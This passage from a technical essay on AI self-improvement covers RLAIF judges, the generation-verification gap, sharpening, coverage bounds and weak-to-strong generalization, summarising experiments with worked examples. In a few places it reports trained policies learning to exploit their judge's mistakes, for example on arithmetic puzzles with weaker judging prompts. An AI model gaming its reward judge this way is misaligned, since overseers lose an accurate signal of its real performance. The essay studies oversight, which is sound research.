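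$$\pi_w(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi(y\mid x)\,w\big(s_g(x,y)\big)$$

The generation-verification gap is the resulting change in average quality:

$$\text{gap}(\pi,g)=J(\pi_w)-J(\pi)$$

If $w$ is 1 for scores above a threshold and 0 for the rest, reweighting discards the answers the judge rejects. If $w(s)=e^{s/\beta}$, reweighting gives the optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective from earlier, so the definition also covers ordinary RLAIF.

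For a single prompt, a line of algebra shows that the gap equals $\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(w,u)/\mathbb{E}_\pi[w]$, the covariance of weight and quality divided by the average weight. It is therefore positive whenever the judge tends to give higher weights to better answers. The judge does not have to be right most of the time or be able to answer the question itself.

The size of the gap can mislead when policies differ in strength. A policy that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one point, and its few remaining mistakes are probably hard to spot. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each prompt by the largest gain possible there:

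$$\text{gap}_{\text{rel}}(\pi,g)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_w}[u(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[u(x,y)]}{u_{\max}-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[u(x,y)]}\right]$$

Training turns a gap into a better policy under three conditions. The policy's answers to the same prompt must vary in quality, or there is nothing to choose between. The judge's scores must be informative about that quality. The updated policy must closely match the reweighted distribution. If its average quality differs from that distribution's by at most $\varepsilon$, average quality improves by at least the gap minus $\varepsilon$.

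### Filtering more than once

Suppose that a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and that its judge accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge accepts 320 of the 400 right ones and 240 of the 600 wrong ones, so 57% of the accepted answers are right. If training reproduces that proportion, one round of filtering and training raises the model's accuracy by 17 points, despite the judge's errors.

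The gain from a further round depends on whether the judge's errors are independent of its earlier ones. If they are, each round of filtering doubles the odds of a right answer, because the judge is twice as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. The model starts with 2 right answers for every 3 wrong ones, so the odds would go from 2:3 to 4:3, 8:3 and 16:3, raising accuracy from 40% to 57%, 73% and 84%. With enough rounds, accuracy would approach 100% even with a mediocre judge.

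Now suppose that the judge's verdict on a given answer never changes, so it always accepts certain mistakes and always rejects the others. After one round, the policy writes only answers that the judge accepts, and 43% of them are wrong. Filtering again removes nothing, so accuracy stays at 57%. This is the situation gwern described, in which a model comes to rate all its own outputs as equally good.

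Large models seem to be closer to this second case. Song and colleagues had models in Alibaba's Qwen-1.5 family judge each of eight answers per question 64 times. With the larger models, the verdict on most answers hardly varied, so asking the same judge again would have added little. But when Li and colleagues ran another judge repeatedly on the same responses, its verdicts often differed.

A model's errors can also be partly independent from one kind of check to another. Song and colleagues had the same model check answers in three different ways and kept only those that passed all three. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model gained 5.5 points this way, compared with 4.7, 2.4 and 2.0 points when each check was used alone. If the errors had been fully independent, the gain would have been about 8 points by the arithmetic of the example. A judge makes somewhat different mistakes when prompted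 differently, but many of its mistakes remain the same.

The example also assumes that the model has a 40% chance of answering each question correctly. A model that always gets four questions in ten right and always fails the other six has the same overall accuracy, but filtering could not improve it because none of the questions has both right and wrong answers to choose from.

### How large the gap is in practice

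In their main experiments, Song and colleagues had each model judge its own answers. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families and had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. All were base models, which have only been pretrained, because later training may already include some self-improvement. Each model wrote 128 responses per question and judged each response once. The questions came from GSM8K, which contains school arithmetic problems, and MATH, which contains harder competition problems. In some runs, the judge only labelled a response "Correct" or "Incorrect", and its probability for "Correct" became the score. In others, it reasoned in writing first and then gave a verdict or a score from 1 to 10. In still others, it compared responses in pairs, as in a knockout tournament.

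These are the GSM8K results for the Qwen-1.5 models when the judge reasoned before scoring and the filter kept scores of 8 or more:

| Parameters | Accuracy before filtering (%) | Gap (points) | Relative gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| 4 billion | 50.2 | 2.1 | 6.9 |
| 7 billion | 53.2 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| 14 billion | 63.9 | 1.7 | 8.0 |
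| 32 billion | 70.3 | 1.8 | 8.4 |
| 72 billion | 74.6 | 2.5 | 15.0 |

The absolute gap stays near two points from 4 billion parameters upwards, far below the 17 points in the example. The relative gap grows with model size, except for a dip at 7 billion. Song and colleagues conjecture that it rises in proportion to the logarithm of pretraining compute, provided the judging method is stable. Labelling without reasoning was not stable, and with one threshold it lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 5.6 points.

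They also conclude that small models cannot improve themselves, since models such as the smallest Qwen-2 get some answers right but show no gap under nearly all methods of judging. In their detailed results, however, that model gained 4.6 points on GSM8K with simple labelling and a suitable threshold, though only 0.2 when it reasoned before its verdict. Small models clearly judge badly when they have to explain themselves, but the claim that they cannot improve themselves is too strong.

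When one model judged another's answers, the gap was larger when the judge had more pretraining compute and smaller when the policy did. A stronger policy makes fewer mistakes, and those it makes are harder to detect. A weaker judge could still help a stronger policy in some cases, but Song and colleagues found no guarantee of a positive gap.

Song and colleagues then repeated the cycle on GSM8K with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, fine-tuning each model on the answers it had accepted. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as quickly in the large models as in the small ones. On MATH this took four rounds. With simple labelling, the gap was nearly gone after one. gwern's figure of two or three useful rounds fits these results well. Song and colleagues suggest that the policy settles on wrong answers that the judge accepts, and that its answers become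 less varied as it does so.

Some of the improvement in the first round came from better formatting rather than judgement. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models improved by more than their gap because fine-tuning taught them to put the final answer in the form the test required. An experimenter who compared only accuracy before and after training would have mistaken this for better mathematics.

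### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, start from the puzzle that the data processing inequality poses: if self-training adds no information, why does it help? Their answer is that a model can contain a good answer without being able to find it cheaply. They define a self-reward $r_{\text{self}}(y\mid x)$, a score that the starting model $\pi_{\text{base}}$ itself supplies, and use the term sharpening for any process that moves the model's probability towards the responses with the highest self-reward. The score could be a verdict from the model acting as judge. For their theorems they use the simplest option, the log-probability that the model gives to the whole response:

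$$r_{\text{self}}(y\mid x)=\log\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)$$

A model's most probable response can be hard to find. Suppose a model starts its answer with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. Ten equally likely continuations follow A, and only one follows B. The most probable complete answer then starts with B, at 40%, while each answer that starts with A has a probability of 6%. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step, picks A and misses the most probable answer. The number of possible continuations grows exponentially with length, and finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that no efficient general method is known. Calculating the probability of a given response, however, takes one pass through the network, so in this sense recognising the answer is easier than producing it.

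Best-of-n sampling avoids the search by having the model write $n$ responses and keep the one with the highest self-reward. In the small case, a single sample gives the B answer 40% of the time, while the best of five gives it 92% of the time. Engineers can then fine-tune the model on the winners from many prompts, so that the extra sampling happens during training instead of at every query. Once the best answer has a probability above one half, greedy decoding will always find it too.

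Reinforcement learning can do the same job. With the log-probability as reward and the usual KL penalty, the optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

With $\beta=1$, this squares all the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which raises the probability of the B answer from 40% to 82%. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the policy puts all its probability on the most likely response.

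This gives gwern's question a concrete answer, but only for a parallel process: the student compresses many short attempts and a choice among them. Huang and colleagues point to other work showing that a model cannot in general compress long serial reasoning, where each step needs the result of the one before, into an immediate answer. A policy may still learn to write out such reasoning more reliably, but it has to keep writing it out.

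### Coverage

Best-of-n can select only from what the model writes. Huang and colleagues express this limit as a coverage coefficient:

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $y^*(x)$ is the response with the highest self-reward. If the model writes that response one time in 50 on every prompt, the coefficient is 50, and 50 samples have a 64% chance of including it. If it writes the response one time in a million, 50 samples will almost certainly miss it. The judge can only score responses that are sampled, so in practice a very rare response is little more useful than one the model can never write.

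Their theorem for best-of-n followed by fine-tuning bounds the total number of samples that are enough:

$$m=O\left(\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,\log(|\Pi|/\rho)\,\log(1/\delta)}{\delta\,\epsilon^{2}}\right)$$

With this many samples, there is a probability of at least $1-\rho$ that the trained model puts at least $1-\delta$ of its probability on its best response for all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of prompts. $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could produce. A matching lower bound shows that, in the worst case, any method that only samples from the starting model and reads its probabilities needs a number of samples proportional to $C_{\text{cov}}$. A version that adjusts the number of samples to each prompt needs fewer samples to reach high accuracy.

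The guarantees rest on strong assumptions. The network must be able to represent the distribution of best-of-n answers, and training must find the best fit to them. The reinforcement learning version also assumes that the top response leads every other by a fixed margin and that the candidate policies stray only a bounded distance from the starting model. A variant that deliberately explores unusual responses can avoid the dependence on coverage if the learner can use a model's scores for some responses to predict its scores for others. Huang and colleagues prove this for a simple class of linear models, but not for language models.

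Above all, the theorems guarantee that the model will reach the answer it scores highest, and that answer may be wrong. If the B answer in the small case is a mistake, sharpening turns a model that makes it 40% of the time into one that makes it nearly every time. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) finds that the rewards it studied, which come from a model's own confidence or from agreement among its samples, all sharpen the starting distribution. This helps when the model's confident answers tend to be correct and fails badly when they don't.

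Huang and colleagues found that a model's confidence was a useful guide to its better answers more often than not. They tested seven models on six sets of questions in mathematics, logic and science. Choosing the most probable of up to 50 samples beat a single random sample for every model on every task. Results against greedy decoding were mixed, but every model improved on it in at least one task. Most of the gain came within the first 10 or 20 samples. More samples sometimes made the answers worse, because short responses tend to have higher probability and the ones chosen skipped the reasoning.

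Fine-tuning on the winners preserved at least part of the benefit. It raised the accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, by 19% on MATH, 12% on a logic test and 2% on GSM8K, relative to greedy decoding before training. Mistral-7B gained 9% on MATH, with an uncertainty of more than 5 points. These figures overstate the method's benefit because Huang and colleagues chose the model-task pairs that had looked most promising and reported the best checkpoint from each run. They also did not test a model that judges by reading an answer and giving a verdict, as RLAIF does.

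Nearly all the models got most questions right in at least one of 50 samples, which suggests that a better judge could pick out many more correct answers. Part of this result is due to the format of the tests. The logic questions are true-or-false and some of the science questions are multiple choice, so 50 guesses would usually include the right answer.

### Facts

When a model judges an answer about a fact, such as the gender of a French noun, there are no steps to check. Song and colleagues therefore expected models to gain nothing from filtering their own answers to factual questions. They tested this on 3,610 items from Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into a search engine. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% correctly, and filtering by its own judgement added at most 0.3 percentage points. No model gained a full point, and several lost accuracy. Song and colleagues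 conclude that a fact either appeared in a model's training data or did not, so having the model check its own answer adds little.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found that models learning new facts could tell whether a proposed answer was correct before they could supply the answer themselves. They invented 150 facts, such as that a drug named Hoibalbali cures a disease named Blue Striped Axzazari, and fine-tuned eight models from four families on sentences that stated them. The models never saw the test questions in training. The gap between recognition and recall appeared in every family. It usually closed with more training, but reopened when the models were then trained on unrelated facts, because recall faded faster than recognition.

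They found a similar pattern in commercial models, using share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, which the web covers to different degrees. The models could neither recall nor recognise the rarest facts, and could do both for the most common ones. For facts in between, they could recognise more than they could recall. On basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores and 12% of incorrect ones. If those rates also held for its own answers, keeping only the ones it accepted in one round of checking would raise its accuracy from 50% to 87%.

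These results may not hold when a model judges its own answers, because the wrong answers in the experiment came from the experimenters, and a model's own mistakes already look right to it. Davidson and colleagues did not test best-of-n selection. They suggest that Song and colleagues found no gap because the models had seen the facts often enough for recall to catch up with recognition. But those models failed most of the questions, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation unless they knew each fact either well or not at all. The source of the wrong answers is at least as likely an explanation, and so is the method of judging. The models in *The Future of Facts* reasoned before each verdict, while those tested on Natural Questions only labelled the answer.

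When Davidson and colleagues retrained models on a changed version of a fact, the models began to give the new answer but still accepted the old one. A judge with this flaw would reward an outdated answer as much as a current one. Raising the commercial models' reasoning effort did not meaningfully change recall or overall recognition.

A model may recognise a correct answer perfectly and still be unable to select it, because it never generates that answer. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes cases in which a model ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one but never produced it in 1,000 attempts. In these cases the gap as Song and colleagues define it is zero, because reweighting the policy's answers cannot add a missing one. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found the same limit in training. Reinforcement learning made models recall facts more reliably by strengthening correct answers that they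 had rarely given, but it added no new facts.

How often a correct answer turns up depends partly on how the model answers. According to *Thinking to Recall* (2026), a model that reasons first can give correct answers that it would otherwise practically never produce, even over many attempts. One reason is that recalling related facts helps the model recall the one it needs, although inventing a fact along the way makes a wrong answer more likely. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) concludes that the strongest models are limited mainly by failing to recall facts they have stored, especially rare facts and those asked about in the reverse of the order used in the training text. If so, a closed loop has a good deal of stored knowledge to work with, as long as the model's samples sometimes include it.

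### Checking a solution and recognising good style

Many reasoning tasks have a logical gap between solving and checking, meaning that the task itself makes checking easier, whoever does it. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a solution as a path of deductions from the premises to the conclusion. The solver has to find the path, while the checker only has to confirm each step of a given path. With five possible moves at each of ten steps, there are almost ten million paths to search but only ten steps to check.

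A model does not automatically benefit when answers are easier to check than to write. Song and colleagues tested models with 288 sudoku puzzles on a 4-by-4 grid. A few lines of code can check a solution without error by confirming that each row, column and block contains the numbers 1 to 4. Yet most of the models gained nothing from judging their own solutions, and only some of the largest improved more than slightly. Among the base models, the largest Qwen-2 improved most, from 9% to 26% correct, and its instruction-tuned version went from 8% to 31%. A perfect checker would have left only correct solutions. Song and colleagues guess that the pretraining data contained many checks of mathematical work but few of sudoku. Computational complexity theory cannot explain the result, because it describes how difficulty grows with the size of the puzzle, not how well a particular model handles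 a small one.

Language models can also be better at writing an answer than at judging one. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) cites a finding that they are better at writing test oracles, the code that decides whether a program's output is correct, than at telling which oracles are correct. One likely reason is that a model writing an oracle can choose a check it is sure of, but a model judging one has to assess whatever code it receives.

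For essays, advice and conversation, there is often no procedure to follow. Davidson and colleagues call the gap in such cases aesthetic, and note that language models can prefer a stronger model's writing to their own without being able to match it. A judge can do this because it was trained on a lot of good writing and can recognise how it looks. This relies on a correlation between appearance and quality, which can fail. A judge that goes by familiarity prefers a polished proof with one false step to a clumsy but sound proof, whereas checking the steps would reveal the error.

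A positive gap can come from a judge that recognises better reasoning or from one that recognises better-looking answers. In a policy's ordinary output, the better-reasoned answers usually look better too, so both judges would raise accuracy in the first round. Their scores diverge when the policy changes its style without changing its reasoning. Li and colleagues' judge was of the second kind, since it had learned to recognise length. Huang and colleagues use log-probability, which is close to a pure measure of how typical a text is for the model.

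He and colleagues offer some evidence that the difference affects how long improvement lasts. Rewards based on confidence or agreement first raised performance and then lowered it with every method they tried. When the reward instead came from the model checking answers, on a task where checking is easier than solving, performance kept improving. They describe this result as preliminary, and it comes from the kind of task where a logical gap is easiest to find.

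Many of the tasks developers use RLAIF for fall between the two kinds. A judge that compares summaries can check each claim against the original document, because the document is in the prompt. It can't check in the same way whether a summary picks out what matters or reads well, so it relies on what good summaries usually look like.

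## Whether a trained model can surpass its judge

Whether a policy can surpass the judge used to train it depends on what "surpass" means. The policy might only improve on its own starting point, write better answers than the judge would, or correctly answer questions that the judge gets wrong.

A model might surpass its judge when checking an answer is easier than finding one. Suppose a judge can solve only 42% of a set of integrals, but can check a proposed solution to almost any of them by differentiating it. A policy trained on its verdicts might learn to solve 90% without ever contradicting a verdict. It is harder for the policy to be right where the judge's verdicts are wrong, because training then rewards the wrong answer. Few experiments test this directly, and a higher score after training usually shows only that the policy has improved.

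### Lee and colleagues' experiments

In an early test, Lee and colleagues trained PaLM 2 XS, the smallest model they used from Google's PaLM 2 family, to summarise Reddit posts and to give helpful replies in conversation. In the main version, they trained a reward model on the choices of a much larger judge, PaLM 2 L. In a second version, called direct scoring, the judge's scores from 1 to 10 replaced the reward model. Human raters then ranked the trained model's answers against those it gave before reinforcement learning. A win rate of 50% for the trained model would mean that the raters had no overall preference.

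| Task | Judge | Method | Preferred over baseline (%) | After correcting for length (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | PaLM 2 L | Reward model | 71 | 59 |
| Summaries | PaLM 2 XS | Reward model | 68 | 59 |
| Summaries | PaLM 2 XS | Direct scoring | 74 | 65 |
| Helpful dialogue | PaLM 2 L | Reward model | 63 | 61 |
| Helpful dialogue | PaLM 2 XS | Direct scoring | 66 | none given |

The trained model beat its starting point every time. A judge of the same size as the model did almost as well as the larger judge (68% versus 71%), and the difference was not statistically significant.

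Only the last row also shows that the policy writes better than its judge. In the summary experiments with a same-size judge, the judge was a general instruction-tuned version of PaLM 2 XS, while the starting policy was a version fine-tuned on Reddit summaries. Raters never saw the judge's own summaries, so those results don't establish whether the trained policy writes better than the judge. In the last row, the judge and the starting policy were the same checkpoint, so a reply that beats the starting policy's also beats what the judge would have written. Lee and colleagues therefore call this case strict self-improvement. People still played a small part, since the team chose the final checkpoint partly by reading about a dozen examples. The experiment also doesn't show whether the policy was ever right where the judge was wrong.

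Differences in length make all these figures harder to interpret. Summaries from the policy trained under the larger judge averaged 164 characters, against 132 for the baseline, and raters may prefer longer summaries just because they are longer. Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the raters' choice from the ratio of the two lengths, and used it to estimate the win rate at equal length. This lowered the first figure from 71% to 59%, removing more than half of the policy's lead over an even split. They acknowledge that the correction is imperfect. It may remove too much, since a longer summary can be better because it includes more of the post.

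The paper gives no length-corrected figure for the strict case. If length mattered as much there as in the directly scored summaries, the 66% rate would fall to about 57%. If it mattered as little as in the other dialogue experiment, the rate would be about 64%. Either would still be a modest improvement.

### Gains from a stronger critic

When the judge is much stronger than the model being trained, a gain may only mean that the model is catching up. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that this explained most of the progress open models had made with RLAIF. Developers commonly fine-tuned a model on answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, then trained it on preferences from the stronger GPT-4. The second stage looked impressive partly because the first had used a weaker teacher.

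To test this, they gave several base models the same prompts and compared two kinds of training. In the first, a model learned from GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts and then from GPT-4's preferences on the rest. In the second, it imitated GPT-4's answers to all of them. GPT-4 then compared each model's responses to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. Preference training raised the win rate by more than 10 points for most models, but imitating GPT-4 did as well or better for all of them. When GPT-4 both wrote the initial answers and supplied the preferences, the preference stage added little or nothing. The results were similar with Anthropic's Claude in GPT-4's place. The test should have favoured preference training, because the same model, with the same prompt template, judged the answers in training and at the end.

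Sharma and colleagues illustrate a possible reason with 100 answers ranked by quality. The student's answers cluster around the 40th percentile and the teacher's around the 80th. A student that imitates the teacher ends up near the 80th percentile. A student that learns from preferences between its own answers improves but remains well below the teacher, because its samples contain hardly any of the best answers, which is the coverage problem again. They add that a student trained this way could overtake the teacher if its samples sometimes included answers above the 80th percentile.

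The critique applies well to Lee and colleagues' experiments with PaLM 2 L, where the smaller model may have gained some of the larger one's ability. It does not explain their strict case, where the critic was no stronger than the policy. But the baseline there could still have been weak in another sense if instruction tuning had not brought out all the model could do, and reinforcement learning would then have been sharpening the policy.

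### Learning from weak preference pairs

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) offers a stronger reply because it removes the stronger critic. The researchers started from an intermediate version of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. In the original recipe, large models write answers and GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, scores them. Geng and colleagues instead trained the student with DPO on pairs of answers from Qwen 2.5 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, always treating the larger model's answer as the better one. No judge read the answers, but this rule agreed with GPT-4o's choice 80.5% of the time.

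The student's average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original recipe. In a preliminary experiment, supervised fine-tuning on answers from weaker models lowered the average of Llama 3.1 8B from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on pairs of the same answers raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

A student trained on preference pairs learns from the difference between two answers, so it can surpass both. Geng and colleagues showed this using a deliberately trivial measure of quality, the number of bold section headings. They trained a model that normally wrote 5.9 headings per answer to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two. Afterwards it wrote 81. When it was trained to imitate the three-heading answers instead, it wrote 4.4. The result also shows that preference training can overshoot, because the pairs included no example of too many headings, and almost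 every word the model wrote became one.

The headline result is less clear evidence that weak models can improve a stronger one. Qwen 2.5 3B averaged 57.5, about the same as the student, and was far better at competition mathematics, scoring 63.1 on MATH against the student's 31.2. Training raised the student's MATH score to 42.6, but the student may just have become more like a model that was better at mathematics. Other results partly avoid this problem. When the student was trained to prefer Llama 3.2 3B's answers to Llama 3.2 1B's, its accuracy on school arithmetic rose from 76.0% to 81.5%, although the 3B model scored only 75.7%.

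The cleanest test produced the least impressive gain. Llama 3.1 8B was trained to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B model from the same family, so none of the preferred answers were better than what it could already write. Its average score rose by 0.4 points. Reversing the preferences lowered the score by 0.7, which suggests that the difference in quality between the answers had a small but real effect.

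These experiments show that preference training does not need a critic stronger than the student, but not that a model can improve without outside input. The student had already learned from human-written and GPT-4o answers, and the researchers supplied the knowledge that larger models usually answer better.

### Judges no better than the policy

In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) used a judge that was weaker than the policy at the task itself. Their method, called RLSR, trains a policy on a judge's verdict of "correct" or "incorrect", without a reference solution. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek's outputs, initially scored 50% on the qualifying exam of the 2025 MIT Integration Bee, a contest in solving integrals. The judge, GPT-4o, scored 42%. After training on 9,000 synthetic integrals, the policy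 scored 67% and was still improving when the team stopped because of the cost.

The policy already scored higher than its judge, GPT-4o, before training, so training was not what put it ahead. The experiment shows that feedback from a weaker solver can improve a stronger one. GPT-4o's exam score measures only how well it finds integrals, so it may still be good enough at checking them to give useful feedback.

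In another experiment, Qwen 2.5 7B generated its own practice problems, solved them, and learned from the verdicts of a frozen copy of itself. Its exam score rose by 8 percentage points to 43% and then levelled off. Here the trained model did produce better answers than its judge would have, because the judge was a copy of the model before training. Simonds and colleagues attribute the plateau to the frozen judge and suggest training the judge as well, as Meta's work on self-rewarding models had done. However, the exam has only 20 problems, so the gain amounts to fewer than two problems. The practice problems also imitated the exam's style, so it is hard to tell how far the skill would transfer.

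On a simpler set of integrals, the judge accepted about 10% of incorrect answers and rejected about 10% of correct ones, yet the policy kept improving. On arithmetic puzzles, training with the best of four judging prompts improved the policy by about 20%, matching training with an exact checker. With the other three prompts, the policy learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, tried using a frozen copy of the model being trained as the judge on medical and scientific questions with no single correct answer. The judge decides whether a response meets each criterion on a list. Most methods would give the whole response one reward. To get more detailed feedback from the same judge, Grad2Reward calculates how strongly each token influenced the judge's decision, using the gradient of the decision's log-probability with respect to that token's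 embedding (its numerical representation inside the network). It then divides the reward among the tokens in proportion to a softmax of these influences.

A Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters went from 32.2 to 44.5 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. The same judge with one reward per response gave 39.5, so the finer feedback accounts for 5 of the 12 points gained. Using a 30-billion-parameter judge gave 45.9, only 1.4 points more than the frozen copy. The results with frozen copies as judges can be set beside the one with GPT-4o:

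| Task | Policy | Judge | Judge's own score | Policy before | Policy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integration exam (%) | Qwen 7B, distilled | GPT-4o | 42 | 50 | 67 |
| Integration exam (%) | Qwen 2.5 7B | Frozen copy | 35 | 35 | 43 |
| HealthBench | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Frozen copy | 32.2 | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| HealthBench | Llama 3.1 8B | Frozen copy | 45.5 | 45.5 | 51.1 |
| ResearchQA | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Frozen copy | 41.2 | 41.2 | 55.0 |

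In each case the trained policy ends well above the judge's own score. The HealthBench and ResearchQA figures need some caution because the criteria came with the datasets. If a criterion says the answer should mention a certain warning sign, it supplies the medical knowledge and the judge only has to check for the sign. The tests were also graded by other language models. These were larger than the judge, and two from different families both found that the policy had improved, but they could favor the same kinds of answers as the judge.

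The gain was much less visible on questions with fixed answers. After training on science questions, the policy scored 26.1% on GPQA-Diamond, a hard multiple-choice science test, compared with 24.7% after training with one reward per response. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of better factual accuracy. But each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%, and probably neither policy had learned anything the test could detect.

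### Right where the judge is wrong

The experiments that bear most directly on correcting a judge predate most of this work. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a weak model's labels could bring out the abilities of a much stronger one. The team, at OpenAI, wanted an analogy for people supervising models more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a large model on those labels. They also trained the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

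$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the large model trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the other two. A student that outscores its supervisor on the same questions must get some right that the supervisor gets wrong.

This happened consistently. On 22 language classification datasets, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap. This rose to nearly 80% with an added training term that encouraged the student to be confident in its own predictions, even where they disagreed with the labels. Results were much worse for reward modelling, the task closest to RLAIF, where the student had to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer.

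Burns and colleagues thought the weak model's labels identified the task but gave no new knowledge to the strong model, which had already learned much of what it needed. In terms of the earlier information bound, the strong model's pretraining provided information that its weak judge lacked. Learning from weak labels may also have been easier for the strong model than it would be for a superhuman one, because its pretraining text contained many examples of people doing these tasks well.

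*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers how a student that is 60% accurate can learn from a teacher that is 70% accurate and reach 75%. It attributes the gain to complementary knowledge, meaning that each model gets some questions right that the other gets wrong. If the two made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would be right on 88% of questions, well above 75%. If the teacher got right everything that the student did, they would cover only 70% between them.

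Later work has tried to identify which weak labels are reliable. In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024), a strong model that learned from all of Llama 2 7B's solutions reached an accuracy of 42.4%. A more selective method, which did not use the correct answers, raised this to 53.7%, almost as high as the 54.2% obtained by keeping only solutions with correct answers. Much of the gap therefore came from imitating the weaker model's mistakes. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) extends the method to reward models and finds that gains on familiar kinds of preferences can fail when the preferences change, so a student that surpasses its judge on one set of comparisons may not do so on another.

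### When a judge's mistakes cancel out

A student can correct its judge even without extra knowledge, as long as the judge's mistakes are independent. Suppose eleven labels bear on the same question, and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right whenever at least six are right, and this has probability

$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}(0.7)^k(0.3)^{11-k}\approx 0.92.$$

A student rarely sees eleven labels for the same answer, but it sees many labels on similar answers. If it cannot memorise each one, it has to learn a rule that fits most of them. Random mistakes do not follow a rule, so the student tends not to learn them. When labels are right less than half the time, combining them lowers accuracy. For example, the majority of eleven labels that are each 40% accurate is right only 25% of the time.

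Combining several of a judge's labels for each answer can remove its random mistakes, but not its systematic ones. If a judge always mislabels one kind of answer, which makes up 20% of the total, and labels the rest correctly 87.5% of the time, its overall accuracy is 70%. Taking the majority of eleven labels per answer almost eliminates the random mistakes and raises accuracy to almost 80%, but more labels will never raise it above 80%. A model trained on these labels learns the remaining mistakes as though they were part of the task.

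Lee and colleagues' same-size judge, PaLM 2 XS, agreed with human preferences between summaries only 62.7% of the time, while the reward model trained on its labels agreed 66.4% of the time. Averaging may explain the difference. In 56% of pairs, the judge chose the same position even after the two summaries were swapped, and averaging the two orders largely cancels that bias. This is only weak evidence, because the two agreement rates come from different samples and, with PaLM 2 L, the reward model scored lower than its judge.

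Geng and colleagues prove a related result for logistic regression, where both student and teachers are directions in a space of $d$ dimensions. A model's accuracy depends on the cosine $\alpha$ of its angle with the true direction. The student learns to prefer the labels of a better teacher $c$ to those of a worse teacher $r$, and the sign of the following quantity decides whether it can improve:

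$$\kappa=(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\,e_c-e_r\rangle$$

Here $\alpha_0$ is the student's cosine, and $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ are the parts of the three normalised models that point away from the truth. The first term is the useful signal from the difference between the teachers. The second measures how much the teachers' errors line up with the student's. The student improves with high probability if $\kappa$ is positive, the dimension is high enough and training stops in time, even if it started out better than both teachers.

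For example, suppose a student has 80% accuracy and its two teachers have 67% and 60%, which correspond to cosines of about 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. The first term is 0.072. If the errors point in random directions in 10,000 dimensions, the second term is typically around 0.006, so the student should improve. But if the better teacher's errors point the same way as the student's, and the worse teacher's are unrelated to both, the second term rises to about 0.42 and training moves the student away from the truth.

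Shared errors are a realistic worry for language models, since many of them learn from similar text, and a judge that is a frozen copy of the policy starts with exactly the policy's blind spots. Burns and colleagues note that the errors in their weak labels depended on the example rather than being uniform random noise. Such errors are much harder to remove.

It also matters which kind of mistake the judge makes. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out that accepting a wrong answer reinforces flawed reasoning, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. They had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming problems and visual puzzles, with or without a critique from a second copy of the stronger model. In three of five pairings, the critique reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to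 10 percentage points. It didn't help in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. They did not train a policy on the improved labels. Still, the method suits a policy that is more capable than its judge, because a second copy of the policy can help correct the judge's verdicts.

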